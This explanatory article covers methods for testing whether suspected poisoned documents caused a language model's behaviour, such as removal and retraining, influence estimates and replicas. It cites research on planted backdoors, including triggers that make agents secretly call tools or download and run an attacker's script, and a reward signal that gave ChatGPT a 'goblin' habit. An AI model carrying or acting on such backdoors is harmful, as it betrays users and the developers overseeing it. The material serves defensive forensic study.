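# Testing whether suspected poisoned documents caused an AI model's behaviour: removal, retraining, influence estimates and canaries

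## What does it mean to say that certain documents caused a behaviour?

Data poisoning means planting documents in an AI model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. It is a particular worry for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because developers train them on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists poisoning among the known attacks on generative AI.

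When a model misbehaves and investigators find suspicious documents in its training data, they have to show that those documents are responsible. They can remove the documents and retrain the model, estimate the documents' influence mathematically, or compare the model's responses to planted strings with its responses to strings that nobody planted. What each test can prove depends on what "caused" means, which in turn depends on how training turns text into behaviour.

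### How training turns documents into behaviour

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of tokens and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually comes next. Nobody writes down the answers the model should give. If thousands of documents name Paris as the capital of France, training moves the parameters towards values that make "Paris" the likely continuation of "The capital of France is".

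The adjustment happens in small steps. For each batch of documents the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the actual next tokens a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which shows for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and it shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single document z, a gradient step is

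θ_new = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, ℓ for the loss and η for the size of the step. The step can alter every parameter at once, and the next step starts from the altered values. After a great many such steps the contributions have run together, and no part of the finished model carries a label with the name of the document that shaped it. This is why an investigator cannot simply open the model and look.

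In the shorter fine-tuning stage that follows, the developer trains the model on selected examples, such as questions with good answers or harmful requests with refusals. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers with a reward signal and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Bad behaviour can therefore come from pretraining documents, fine-tuning examples or rewards.

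### Poison, backdoors and organic causes

A poisoned document is a training document that someone planted to change how the trained model behaves. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase or context, called the trigger, is present. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model acts normally when the trigger is absent. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears.

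Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest published pretraining experiment of this kind, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They made each poisoned document from a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger string and a stretch of random tokens, so that models trained on them would produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using three seeds for each set-up (a seed fixes the random choices in a training run, so two seeds give two different models from the same data). With 250 poisoned documents the backdoor worked at every model size, and with 100 they saw no successful attack. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all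 on their percentage of the data.

Many strange behaviours have an organic cause, meaning ordinary training data or an ordinary reward that produces a bad behaviour although nobody planted it for that purpose. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to a scanning error that ran together two columns of text from 1950s journal papers. A translation error probably helped spread the term later, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. When they fed snippets of the original papers to several models, OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently completed them with the term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not.

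Rewards can also cause a behaviour without any poisoned document. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that such talk was especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the cause was a reward signal that accidentally favoured creature metaphors. From the outside, a quirk concentrated in one setting looks much like a backdoor with a trigger, but an investigator who searched only the documents would have missed the cause.

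### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are fictional. A developer has trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Users notice that it gives a particular false answer on 62% of prompts that contain a certain phrase, and on 1% of other prompts. Investigators search the training data and find 400 documents that contain the phrase, each about 1,000 tokens long. They believe these documents, called the suspect set, caused the behaviour.

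Together the documents hold 400,000 tokens, which is 0.000004% of the 10-trillion-token corpus, or one token in every 25 million. That small share is not enough to rule them out, because in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents with roughly the same number of tokens were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish. But those experiments don't establish that the same share could matter here. The fictional corpus is nearly forty times larger than the largest they used, and teaching a model a fluent false answer is different from teaching it to produce gibberish.

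### Cause as a comparison between models

To say that the 400 documents caused the false answer is to make a claim about a model that does not exist yet: the one that the same training would have produced had the data been different. This is the counterfactual model. If it gives the false answer about as often as the accused model does, the documents made little difference. If its rate falls to 1%, they account for nearly all of the behaviour, and a rate of 20% would mean they account for 42 of the 62 percentage points. The claim is one of degree. Written out, the effect of a suspect set S is

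effect of S = E[B(T(D))] − E[B(T(D without S))]

where D is the training data, T the training process, B the number that stands for the behaviour, and E an average over repeated runs.

The average is needed because training is partly random. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) trains many models on random subsets of the data. It defines a document's effect on a model's performance on that same document as the average performance of the models that saw it minus the average performance of those that did not. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates this definition so that the average explicitly includes the randomness of the training algorithm. According to *TRAP* (2026), comparing a single pair of models, one trained with the document and one without, gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy,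 because it depends on one random data split and on chance in training.

Comparing models trained with and without the suspected documents shows what those documents do to models trained this way, but it cannot reconstruct the one training run that produced the model under investigation or trace the false answer through it. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026), a study of which groups of training pictures shape the output of image generators, uses "counterfactual" only in this operational sense, for a comparison between models trained with and without a group.

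Murata and colleagues warn against adding up scores for individual items to estimate a group's effect, because effects within a group interact. Suppose an attacker plants 500 documents when 250 are enough to create a backdoor. Removing any one of them leaves 499, so the backdoor should survive. Each document's leave-one-out effect, meaning the change in behaviour when the model is retrained without it, would then be close to zero, even though the 500 together are the whole cause of the backdoor.

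### Three things to fix first

The question "Did these documents cause the behaviour?" is incomplete until an investigator specifies the behaviour measure, the change made to the data, and the training process that follows. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in general form.

The behaviour measure is the number chosen to represent the behaviour. In the invented case the obvious measure is the rate of false answers, 62% against 1%. Alternatives are the probability that the model gives to the first token of the false answer, or the loss on the whole reply, and these measures may not change together. Removing the documents might cut the probability of the false answer by a third and still leave it the most probable answer. The result also depends on the choice of prompts. In a second set of experiments, with a backdoor that switched the model's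 language from English to German, Souly and colleagues tested both the trigger and similar-looking strings that ought to have no effect. Without such a check, an investigator may mistake general confusion for a backdoor.

The training data can be changed in at least three ways. Deleting the 400 documents removes the false claim, but it also removes every mention of the phrase, so the counterfactual model has never seen the phrase. Another option is to keep the documents and correct the claim in them. A third is to replace them with 400 ordinary documents of the same length, which keeps the amount of text constant. A model that has never seen the phrase might guess, while a model trained on 400 corrections should do better than that. The size of the effect could therefore differ between these two comparisons, even if both are calculated correctly.

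The most faithful test repeats pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from scratch with the same recipe, but researchers usually repeat only part of the process. Souly and colleagues ran their language-switching experiments by resuming the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, and Murata and colleagues retrained large image generators from a fixed pretrained starting point. These shortcuts test only whether the documents had an effect during the repeated part of training. If the model under investigation learned the false claim in pretraining, repeating only its fine-tuning without the 400 documents will show no effect, because the documents had already influenced the model.

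### Five claims that people run together

A sentence such as "the model was poisoned" contains at least five separate claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The most basic claim is that the documents were in the training data. A developer who kept the corpus can search it, preferably in its final version, after filtering and the removal of duplicates. This is much harder for outsiders, who might try membership inference, a statistical test that guesses from a model's responses whether it trained on a given text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that this cannot serve as proof, because nobody can establish how often the test would wrongly flag a model that had not trained on the text. Measuring that rate would require models that are known not to have trained on the text but are otherwise the same, and retraining a large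 model to get them is infeasible. They accept that sound proof can come from specially planted canary strings, watermarked data, or the extraction of training text from the model itself.

The next claim is that the model learned from the documents, which their presence in the training data does not guarantee. In the gibberish experiments, models trained on 100 poisoned documents did not acquire a working backdoor. Learning from the documents also does not establish that they caused the behaviour. A model could reproduce the 400 documents word for word and still give its false answer because of something else.

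Necessity is the claim that the behaviour would not have appeared without the documents, like the "but for" test in law. Comparison with a counterfactual model tests this directly. Finding a trigger is not enough to establish necessity. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports image classifiers, trained in the standard way on clean data, that respond to small patterns much as a backdoored model would. Necessity can also fail when the documents contributed to the behaviour. If other pages in the corpus make the same false claim in different words, without the phrase, the model may still give the false answer after the 400 documents are removed.

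To test sufficiency, researchers add the documents to clean data, train a model on the mixture, and check whether the behaviour appears, as in the poisoning experiments. A positive result shows that the documents can produce the behaviour, but not that they did so in the model under investigation, where something else may have caused it. The result also holds only for a given training recipe. In the language-switching experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

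The last claim is that someone planted the documents to produce the behaviour. Comparing models can't test this, because the same tokens produce the same gradient step whether their author was a saboteur or honestly mistaken. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) similarly concludes that nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without information about the structure of the training data. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as who published the 400 documents, when, and whether they appeared together.

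Evidence that certain words trigger a behaviour doesn't by itself show what caused it, as CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) illustrates. The security company sent thousands of prompts to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, using 50 coding tasks under 121 different framings. The share of code with vulnerabilities was 19% with no trigger words and 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to assess the reason, but thought it unlikely that the developer had trained the model to write insecure code. It tentatively suggested that training towards official political values may have left the model with negative associations for certain words. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue that investigators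 should start with a null hypothesis that the model caused harm without any attack.

### What each kind of test observes

In removal and retraining, also called ablation, investigators observe a model trained without the suspect documents. This gives evidence on whether the documents were necessary for the behaviour, and adding them to clean data gives evidence on whether they were sufficient. When the accused model is too expensive to retrain, investigators may instead observe a reduced-scale replica, a smaller model trained on less data. Training data attribution methods score documents by their estimated effect on a behaviour. Investigators typically calculate these scores from the gradients of existing models, so the scores predict the effect of removal without anyone training the counterfactual model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun class such scores as forensic indicators and warn against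 reading them as automatic proof of causality. In a canary comparison, investigators put a random string in the training data on purpose and check whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar strings that were never in the data. This gives evidence on whether the string was present and learned. In the invented case, it could show that text from a given source reached the model and left a trace, but it would not measure the rate of false answers.

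## How does removing the documents and retraining test the claim?

Investigators train a model without the suspected documents and measure its behaviour. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call the effect of removing a training sample the gold-standard definition of its influence. They add that computing this for every sample is infeasible, because each one would need its own retraining. The task is easier with a single suspect set, since investigators can remove all the documents together. But they still need more than two models, because two models can differ for reasons unrelated to the missing documents.

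### Five groups of models

A retraining experiment compares groups of training runs, called arms as in medical trials. All the runs in an arm use the same data. In the invented case described earlier, a 70-billion-parameter model gives a false answer on 62% of prompts that contain a certain phrase, and investigators suspect 400 documents. A full design has five arms.

| Arm | Training data | Claim under test | Expected rate if the accusation is right |
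|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | The whole corpus | The recipe produces the behaviour again | About 62% |
| Suspects removed | The corpus without the 400 documents | The documents were necessary | About 1% |
| Random removal | The corpus without 400 random documents of the same length | Any drop comes from these documents and not from deletion in general | About 62% |
| Matched removal | The corpus without 400 documents on the same topic and from the same sites, but lacking the phrase and the false claim | Any drop comes from the suspicious feature and not from the topic or source | About 62% |
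| Suspects added | A separate, clean corpus plus the 400 documents | The documents are sufficient | Well above 1% |

The full-data arm uses newly trained models because investigators chose the original model for its misbehaviour. If the same recipe gives different rates of the false answer on different runs, the original's rate may be unusually high, and comparing against it would exaggerate the effect of removing documents. The new runs also check the recipe. If they don't reproduce the false answer, either the investigators reconstructed the training wrongly or the original result was a fluke, and a low rate in the suspects-removed arm would not show that the documents caused the answer.

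The random-removal control matters most when the suspect documents are a noticeable share of the data. Four hundred documents are a negligible part of a 10-trillion-token corpus, but they would be 4% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. Deleting that much data can change a model regardless of what the deleted documents contain.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LoRIF*, when they tested an efficient method of the same name for estimating the influence of training examples. They trained GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, on 232,585 blocks of Wikipedia text. For each of ten test passages, they deleted the blocks that LoRIF ranked as most helpful and retrained with three seeds. Deleting the top 25% raised the perplexity of the test passages by 13.1 on average, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The models still made three passes through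 the data, so they also trained for a quarter fewer steps, and Li and colleagues warn that the rise includes this effect. Deleting the 25% of blocks that LoRIF ranked lowest reduced perplexity by 4.2. Both deletions removed the same amount of data, so the loss of training steps cannot by itself explain the rise of 13.1. A random-removal arm provides a similar check without relying on a ranking.

The matched arm tests whether removing similar documents that lack the suspicious feature would also change the model's answers. Suppose the 400 suspect documents come from a handful of sites that cover one subject, and the model has learned most of what it knows about that subject from those sites. Removing any 400 pages from them might change its answers. The matched documents should therefore resemble the suspects in everything except the phrase and the false claim. If removing them cuts the rate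 from 62% to 20%, the investigators can't attribute the whole drop in the suspects-removed arm to the suspicious feature. No match is perfect, so the investigators should choose the matching rules before they see any results.

Berdoz and colleagues ran a similar comparison. They trained small GPT-2-style models on about 2 million tokens from Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright books, and had them generate passages. For four of those passages, they deleted the 20, 50 or 100 training samples (0.1% to 0.6% of the data) that their own method ranked as most influential, then retrained from scratch. They repeated this with samples chosen by other methods, including BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The loss on the passage rose more when they deleted their own method's choices. Because BM25 selects texts that share words with the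 passage, the larger rise suggests influence beyond shared wording. Four passages are too few to show how often this would hold.

The suspects-added arm needs a different base corpus, because adding the suspects back to the corpus they were removed from would just recreate the full-data arm. It is better to use text collected before the documents first appeared. The investigators should also train a model on that text alone, to confirm that the text doesn't produce the false answer by itself. If adding the suspects doesn't produce the false answer, the documents might not cause it, or they might cause it only in combination with other text that the clean corpus lacks.

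### Why one run per arm proves little

Runs with different seeds start from different random parameters and process the documents in a different order, and each small difference changes the gradients at every later step. If the false-answer rate in full-data runs varied between 45% and 75%, a rate of 48% in a single model retrained without the suspected documents would be almost no evidence about whether those documents caused the behaviour.

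Testing that one model more thoroughly doesn't help. If an arm contains I models and the investigators try J prompts on each, the uncertainty in the arm's average is roughly

variance of the average = (variance between runs) / I + (variance between prompts) / (I × J)

Testing a model on more prompts reduces the sampling error but not the variation between training runs. Suppose the rate of the behaviour varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With one model and 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 10.1 points. Using 100,000 prompts lowers it only to 10.0, while training five models and testing each on 1,000 prompts lowers it to 4.5.

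Researchers make this mistake when they evaluate machine unlearning, a family of methods that try to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data, without retraining it in full. According to *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), evaluations often start from a single trained model and repeat only the unlearning step, for example three, five or ten times. The repeats show how much the unlearning step varies, but they all share any peculiarities of that one model. The paper recommends using many independent training seeds.

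### Influence as a shift in a distribution

The usual response to randomness is to average over it. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that the randomness is part of what investigators should be measuring. On their view, each training run draws one model from a distribution of possible models, and the training data determine that distribution. Influence is therefore a change in the distribution:

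influence of S = Δ(distribution of B over runs on D, distribution of B over runs on D without S)

As before, D is the training data, S the documents removed and B the behaviour measure. Δ is any measure of the difference between two distributions, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer three. Mean influence is the difference between the averages, which is the effect defined earlier for a suspect set. Variance influence is the change in how much the runs differ from one another. Wasserstein influence is how far the values in one distribution, taken together, would have to move to match the other.

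The choice between mean and Wasserstein influence can change what an investigator concludes. Suppose that in the invented case every full-data run has a false-answer rate of exactly 62%, and the suspects-removed runs average 31%. That average could arise because every run gives 31%, or because half give 62% and half give 0%. Mean influence is 31 points in both cases, but Wasserstein influence is 31 points in the first and about 44 in the second. In the first case, the documents doubled the rate of a behaviour that would have appeared anyway. In the second, the behaviour would have appeared in full or not at all without the documents, depending on chance.

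In small experiments, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing training data can change how much a model's predictions vary between training runs while barely changing their average. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one point had this effect, and it changed the distribution of predictions more than removing any other point did. Removing a different point moved the average most. With MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, they used influence estimates to pick examples whose removal would change the variance a lot and the average only a little, and retraining confirmed the prediction. The networks were tiny, and the experiments don't show how widely a large language model's behaviour would vary between runs.

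Several researchers had reported that influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining, predict the results of leave-one-out retraining badly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that removing one example from a large dataset only slightly shifts the distribution of possible trained models, so a single retrained model mostly shows noise. A poor match with one retrained model may therefore reflect noise in the retraining more than error in the estimate, and the only way to find out is to retrain many times.

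### A leave-one-out experiment with 2,550 runs

Li and colleagues did this for LoRIF, at a scale small enough to make the retraining practical. They took 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text and chose 50 of them at random before computing any influence scores. They then trained GPT-2 small once on all 1,024 sequences and once more for each of the 50, leaving out only that sequence. They repeated all of these runs with 50 seeds, for a total of 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs.

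Li and colleagues also paired the runs. Within each seed, the full-data model and the 50 leave-one-out models started from the same parameters and trained on the data in the same order. Removing a sequence shrank its batch from eight sequences to seven and left the later batches unchanged. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. The runs within a seed therefore differed only by the missing sequence and its consequences, and subtracting one loss from the other cancelled most of the noise they shared.

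For each of 487 test passages, they averaged the measured effect of each removal over the 50 seeds. They then compared the order of the 50 effects with the order LoRIF predicted, using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. The correlation averaged 0.397 over the test passages, against 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method of the same family.

So the estimates helped predict what retraining would do, but they often got the order wrong. Some of the disagreement is probably measurement noise, which remains even in an average over 50 runs. The published confidence interval for LoRIF, 0.385 to 0.408, covers only the choice of test passages, and a different choice of 50 sequences might move the result further. The conditions were also favourable, because each sequence was about 0.1% of the training data, whereas one suspect document in the invented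 case is one part in ten billion. When the effect shrinks by half, an investigator needs about four times as many runs to detect it amid the same noise.

### How many runs are enough?

An exact permutation test turns a comparison between arms into a probability. Suppose the investigators train three models on the full data, with false-answer rates of 57%, 62% and 68%, and three with the suspect documents removed, with rates of 0.7%, 1.0% and 1.6%. Every full-data model has a higher rate than every suspects-removed model, which is called complete separation.

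Now suppose that removing the documents made no difference. The six rates would then be six draws from the same distribution, and the labels "full data" and "suspects removed" would be arbitrary. There are

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

ways to choose which three of the six models get the label "full data", and all 20 are equally likely. Only one of them gives that label to the three highest rates. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the removal did nothing, is therefore 1/20, or 0.05. With five models per arm there are 252 ways, and complete separation gives p = 1/252, or about 0.004. With one model per arm the p-value can't go below 1/2, however large the gap between the two models.

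The calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, which nobody is likely to know for a large model. It does assume that the investigators treated the six runs alike apart from removing the documents. If they trained all the full-data models first and then updated their software, the update could have caused the gap, so they should alternate between arms. They also have to predict the direction of the gap in advance. If they would have accepted a gap in either direction as evidence, the p-value for three models per arm doubles to 1/10.

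The two groups' results often overlap. Suppose that five full-data models have rates of 55%, 58%, 62%, 66% and 70%, and that five suspects-removed models have rates of 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 60%. Of the 252 ways to assign the labels, three give a difference in averages at least as large as the observed one, so p = 3/252, or about 0.012. The removal almost certainly mattered. But one of the five models trained without the documents still learned the false answer, and an honest report would include that as well as the p-value.

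Investigators can also get more from each run by including the other arms in the comparison. Suppose they train three models in each of the full-data, suspects-removed, random-removal and matched-removal arms, for 12 models in total. If removing documents made no difference in any arm, the three suspects-removed models would have the three lowest rates with probability 1/220. That is nearly as strong as the result from ten models in two arms, and the same runs check two alternative explanations. This design takes two more runs, which is a serious expense when each one repeats the training of a large model.

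A small p-value can still mislead. With complete separation, it depends only on the number of runs, so rates of 61% and 62% could produce the same 1/20 as rates of 1% and 62%. Investigators therefore have to report the size of the gap too. A small p-value can also arise by chance when they test many suspect sets. If they try 20 sets with three models per arm, and none of the sets has any effect, they should still expect one complete separation.

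When investigators pair runs by seed, as Li and colleagues did, the test can swap labels only within a pair, because two models that share a seed resemble each other for that reason alone. With five pairs there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to do this, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/32. Seven pairs are needed to get below 0.01. Pairing makes small effects easier to see, but investigators need more runs to reach the same p-value.

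### When any half of the documents would be enough

Removing documents one at a time can show no effect for any of them even when the group caused the behaviour, as in the earlier example of an attacker who plants twice as many documents as a backdoor needs. Suppose, for simplicity, that any 200 of the 400 suspect documents are enough to teach the model the false answer, and that fewer than 200 have no effect. Each document then has a leave-one-out effect of zero, although together the 400 account for 61 percentage points. Retraining with more seeds would not help, because the leave-one-out effects really are zero.

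One remedy is to give each document a share of the group's effect. If the 400 documents are added to the training data one by one in a random order, with retraining each time, the rate jumps by 61 points when the 200th document arrives. Each document has a 1 in 400 chance of being the 200th, so its average contribution is 61/400, or about 0.15 points, and the 400 contributions add up to the full effect. This average is the document's Shapley value, a concept from game theory. It divides responsibility more fairly than leave-one-out effects do, but calculating it exactly means retraining on every possible subset, which Berdoz and colleagues also class as infeasible.

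Removing all the suspected documents together takes far less compute than removing them one at a time, and it accounts for redundancy among them, but it doesn't show which ones mattered. To find out, investigators can repeatedly halve the set, as programmers do when searching a long list of changes for the one that broke a program.

If a single document is responsible, the investigators can find it by repeatedly halving the set of suspects. They keep 200 of the suspects, remove the rest and retrain. If the retrained models still give the false answer, the responsible document is among the 200 they kept. Otherwise it is among those they removed. They then halve the group that contains it, and after about nine rounds one document is left. With five models per round, this takes at least 45 training runs.

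Halving works differently if any 200 of the suspected documents are enough to produce the false answer. The model still gives that answer when retrained with 200 of them, but not with only half of those 200. The search therefore stops at a set of 200 that is sufficient when combined with the rest of the corpus. This is a useful result, but which 200 documents remain depends on how the investigators happened to split the set, so it doesn't show that those documents were responsible and the others harmless.

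In this situation, investigators can learn more by varying the number of suspect documents. They train models on the corpus with 0, 50, 100, 200, 300 and 400 of the suspects, chosen at random, and plot the false-answer rate against the number of documents. A steep rise at a certain number would suggest that documents beyond it are redundant. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues had its threshold between 100 and 250 documents.

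Halving can also fail when documents work only in combination. Suppose one document links the phrase to an invented company, and another makes the false claim about that company. If the first split separates them, a model trained on either half won't give the false answer, and the investigators may wrongly conclude that no small set is responsible. They can instead remove a quarter of the documents at a time, because some of those removals leave both documents in place. Each finer split requires more retraining runs.

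Errors also accumulate. If each round has a 5% chance of pointing to the wrong half, the chance of at least one mistake in nine rounds is about 37%. Before concluding that a single document caused the behaviour, the investigators should go back to the full suspect set and test that document on its own, with new seeds.

Splitting the suspect set, however finely, doesn't help when pages outside it make the same false claim. The suspects-added arm may then show that the documents can produce the behaviour, while the suspects-removed arm shows that the behaviour occurs without them. *LMD3* (2024) points out that most attempts to trace behaviour to documents assume the responsible set is small compared with the whole corpus. That assumption is probably false for a claim that appears all over the web, so there may be no short list of documents that caused the behaviour.

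### The goblins: a real removal without controls

Researchers ran the experiments above on models they had trained for the purpose, and a removal test on Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also used a backdoor that the experimenters had planted. OpenAI described a case from a model in public use, that of ChatGPT's goblins, in a post on 29 April 2026. The cause was organic, so this is not a proven case of poisoning, but OpenAI found a suspected cause, removed it and checked what happened, much as an investigator of poisoned documents would.

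After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "gremlin" in ChatGPT rose by 52%, a smaller rise than for "goblin". The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest. Because a third of the mentions came from elsewhere, switching off the personality alone could not have removed the habit.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI also tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy setting to the others, and described a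 likely loop in which the reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins more often. Some of its outputs became fine-tuning examples for later training, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words.

This is good evidence about the mechanism, because comparing outputs for the same task is a kind of matched control and ties the preference for creature words to one particular reward. But it does not show how a model trained without that reward would have behaved. OpenAI's post does not report retraining the same model with and without the reward.

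The changes OpenAI made are hard to interpret as an experiment because several overlapped. It retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward signal from training, and filtered training data containing creature words. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after March, which OpenAI attributes to retiring the personality. Retiring it changed the model's instructions but not its training data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit. The Decoder reports that the instruction forbade talk of goblins, pigeons and various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Goblin counts from Codex with that instruction in place therefore reflect the instruction as well as the model.

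Later models do not settle the matter either, because a model trained after the fix also differs from GPT-5.4 in its data, size or training methods, and any of these could change how often it mentions goblins. Outside evidence is also limited. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence up to 1 October 2026 on repetitive habits in eight developers' models, and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases.

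A controlled experiment would need at least four arms, because OpenAI changed both the reward and the data. One arm would keep the creature-friendly reward and the unfiltered data, one would remove only the reward, one would filter only the data, and one would do both. Each arm would need several seeds. Comparing the arms would show how much of the habit came from the reward, how much came from the fine-tuning examples, and whether removing one was enough.

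The feedback loop makes even this design easy to get wrong. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that when a model's behaviour shapes the data it later learns from, removing one item can change everything that comes after it, and that this change is part of the item's effect. In the goblin case, a model trained without the reward would have written different answers, and OpenAI would have turned those into different fine-tuning examples. Each arm should therefore generate its own examples during training. If the investigators reuse the stored examples, the arm without the reward will still learn from goblins that the reward encouraged, and the experiment will understate the reward's effect.

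## Can a smaller or partial training run stand in for the accused model?

In the invented case, running the five-arm experiment with five seeds per arm would require training a 70-billion-parameter model 25 times, so investigators will usually look for a substitute that needs less compute. Each common substitute leaves out part of the original training, and investigators who use one have to assume that the missing part didn't matter.

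| Substitute | What investigators do | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced-scale replica | Train a smaller model on less data, with and without the suspect set | The small model responds to the documents as the accused model did |
| Repeating fine-tuning | Start from the accused model's pretrained version and redo only the later stages | The documents had their effect in the later stages |
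| Continuing from a checkpoint | Load a copy of the model saved partway through training and train onwards | The documents that matter came after that point |
| Machine unlearning | Edit the finished model to act as if it had not seen the documents | The edited model behaves like a retrained one |

### How many suspect documents belong in a replica?

Suppose the investigators train a 700-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens sampled from the original 10 trillion. The model and the corpus are both 100 times smaller than the originals, so each run takes about one ten-thousandth of the original computation.

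A random 1% sample of the corpus would contain about 4 of the 400 suspect documents, which may be too few to teach any model the false answer. If so, a replica trained on that sample would give the false answer on about 1% of prompts with or without those 4 documents, and the investigators might wrongly clear the suspect documents.

The investigators could instead put in all 400 suspect documents. One token in 250,000 would then come from a suspect document, 100 times the original concentration. If concentration matters, the replica may learn a false answer that the accused model would never have picked up from the same documents, and the investigators may wrongly blame the documents.

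The choice depends on whether models respond to the number of poisoned documents or to their share of the data. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in pretraining. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. To separate the effects of corpus size and model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, so the smallest corpus held 6 billion tokens.

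They measured the gibberish backdoor by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of each model's text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the documents were more than 20 times as diluted in the largest model's data as in the smallest's. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

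Taken alone, this result favours keeping all 400 documents in the replica. But Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of backdoors and that more complex behaviours might need more documents. They also did not establish whether such backdoors survive realistic training after pretraining. When they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model with the language-switching backdoor on German questions with English answers, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. A replica that stopped at pretraining would have shown a backdoor that later training almost entirely removed.

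### Later experiments at different sizes

*SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors that make AI agents secretly call tools, provides evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters. Its 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, and success became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not predict it.

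Model size can greatly change the effect of poisoned documents, even when the data stay the same. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same amount of text, 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then made the models into command-line agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's script when it met a file path containing the word "anthropic". They gave each agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the malicious command. The success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Using the smallest model as a replica of the largest would have badly understated the effect, even with every poisoned document in place.

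*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned this way needed fewer poisoned examples to acquire a backdoor than a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family.

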